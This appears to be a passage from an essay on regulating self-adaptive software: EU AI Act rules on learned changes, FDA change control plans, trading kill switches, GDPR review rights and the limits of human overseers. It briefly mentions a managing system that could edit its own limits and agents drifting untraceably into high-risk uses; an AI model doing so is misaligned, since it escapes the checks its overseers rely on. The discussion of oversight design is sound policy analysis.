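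Without an exception for learned changes, a system that kept learning might need repeated assessments. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes a system makes by learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the assessment. The provider thus has to specify the allowed changes in documents, as the designers of a closed list do in software. This legal limit doesn't physically prevent any change, so it still needs technical protection against a managing system that could edit its own limits.

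CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through invented cases. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported or contributed to the series. In one case, a hospital uses a program that estimates patients' risk before surgery. The supplier recalibrates it with data from a larger and more recent group of patients, as a plan declared in advance allows. The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification.

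In another case, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use it to assess employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the retailer would take on the provider's duties.

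Many of the changes self-adaptive software makes fall between these cases. CERRE also considers a retailer that uses the supplier's controls only to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the system may now treat some applicants differently. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. A managing system could make such adjustments every day, so its provider would be wise to state the permitted range of each weight in the first assessment.

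A change within the plan can still cause harm elsewhere. In CERRE's hospital example, another program uses the surgical risk estimates to set ward alarms, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly people, but the alarm program's supplier tested its program with the old estimates. The alarm program may now work less well, although nobody has changed it and neither program has undergone a substantial modification by itself.

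The Act is also written for changes made by a person or company. CERRE considers Article 25 a poor fit for an agent that drifts into a high-risk use through its own behaviour, because nobody chose that use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right, because a provider that can't reconstruct what changed can't show that the change was within the plan.

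In 2022, the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority over similar plans for medical devices. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. In its guidance on software that uses AI, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically.

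Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in head scans of adults. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if that version finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The plan does not cover offering the program for children, however well it performs, because the FDA authorised the plan only for adults.

In the American system, the regulator reviews the plan before anyone relies on it. Under the AI Act, providers assess most systems on the list of high-risk uses themselves, and only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment saves work later but is harder to do properly.

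### Cancelling every order at once

EU financial law is much more specific about stopping software. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. The requirement applies whether the algorithm uses AI or only follows fixed rules.

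A firm or a supervisor can test compliance with this duty by placing orders on several venues, giving the kill command and counting the orders that remain. Testing whether people can "effectively" oversee a system is much harder. The regulation also requires the firm's compliance staff to have access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does.

Under another rule, the trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, even if nobody has noticed a problem. It stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. If the shop's planner had such a limit, it might have to stop after its third database move in a day and wait for the engineer.

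The duty to cancel orders guarantees that trading halts, but cancellation can't undo completed trades, so the firm may still be exposed to losses. If an algorithm buys shares on one exchange and is supposed to sell them on another, cancelling all orders between the two steps leaves the firm holding shares it didn't intend to keep. Someone then has to decide whether to sell them, possibly in a falling market.

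### A human review for the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable protections.

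Article 22 doesn't cover the shop's plans for its servers because they involve no decision about a particular customer. But if the shop also sold on credit, and its managing system tightened the credit rules whenever reports of fraud increased, a customer who was automatically refused credit online could demand that a person review her case. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions Article 22 covers.

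She may have to wait, because organisations generally have a month to respond and can take longer over complex requests. If the review succeeds, she gets her credit. Meanwhile the shop goes on refusing other people under the tightened rule, and she can't use Article 22 to make the shop withdraw it, because the right applies to a single decision, not to the adaptation plan behind it. To learn from these reviews, a shop would have to count how many refusals its staff reversed after each rule change.

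Article 22 still applies when a clerk simply confirms whatever the software recommends. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026 did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the right to human intervention, but it would make fully automated decisions easier to justify, so more people would probably have to rely on that right.

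### A connector, a mediator and an auditor

A review after the decision comes too late for someone who has been waiting in an emergency department. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to influence such systems before they decide. In this proposal, the system must obey laws and established social norms ("hard ethics") and should, where it can, accommodate the moral preferences of individuals and groups ("soft ethics").

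The person deals only with a connector, a program entirely under her control that stores her preferences and negotiates for her. The connector communicates with a mediator, which checks the legal rules and looks for a compromise between her preferences and the system's requirements. The adaptive system stores no model of the person and has to request information about her from the mediator. A neutral third party, perhaps a state-authorised body, audits all three, especially the mediator.

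In one example, a robot registers patients at a hospital and measures their vital signs so that a triage system can decide who should see a doctor first. A patient could tell her connector to share only certain data, or to let elderly patients with similar or lower priority go ahead of her. Clinicians would also have connectors, which would represent their preferences about overtime or how the hospital measures their productivity. The mediator would check each compromise against the law, and an ethics committee would act as auditor. If the parties couldn't agree, a fallback might reduce the system's role or block it.

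This would give patients an influence that Article 14 reserves for the staff. But Boltz and colleagues only proposed the connector and the mediator, without building or evaluating them. They list basic questions as open, including who would own and run them, how to express moral preferences in software, and whether people would use them.

In the triage example, a patient who gives up her place may not know how ill she is, so the mediator would need a medical limit on when she can do so. Legal terms such as "appropriate and proportionate" are also hard to turn into rules a program can check. And the more the connector negotiates by itself, the less the patient decides. Boltz and colleagues want people and systems to be able to react to changes without explicit awareness or formal approvals, but a patient can't object to a change she is unaware of.

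### Responsible without control

Formal powers may also harm the people who hold them. If a company names an engineer as the overseer of its software, it can blame her when something goes wrong, even if she had no real chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a related warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

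In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become inattentive when the automation usually works. The driver had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment for an arrangement that other people had designed.

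The AI Act partly addresses the objection. Article 14 requires providers to give overseers information and a way to intervene, and another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on the companies, so a provider can't excuse a stop button that doesn't work by blaming the engineer who didn't press it.

Neither article says how much time the overseer must have. One could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system that finishes before they understand the alert, but no court will be able to apply the duty before December 2027. Until then, a company could comply on paper by giving an engineer training, a clear display and a stop button, even if the plan she oversees deletes a database copy within seconds.

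Dropping the legal duties would make her position worse, because suppliers could leave out the button as well. A better remedy is for the company to check, before it names her as the overseer, whether she can respond before irreversible harm occurs. If she can't, its records should state that only safeguards protect against that plan, and name the people who approved those safeguards as responsible for it.
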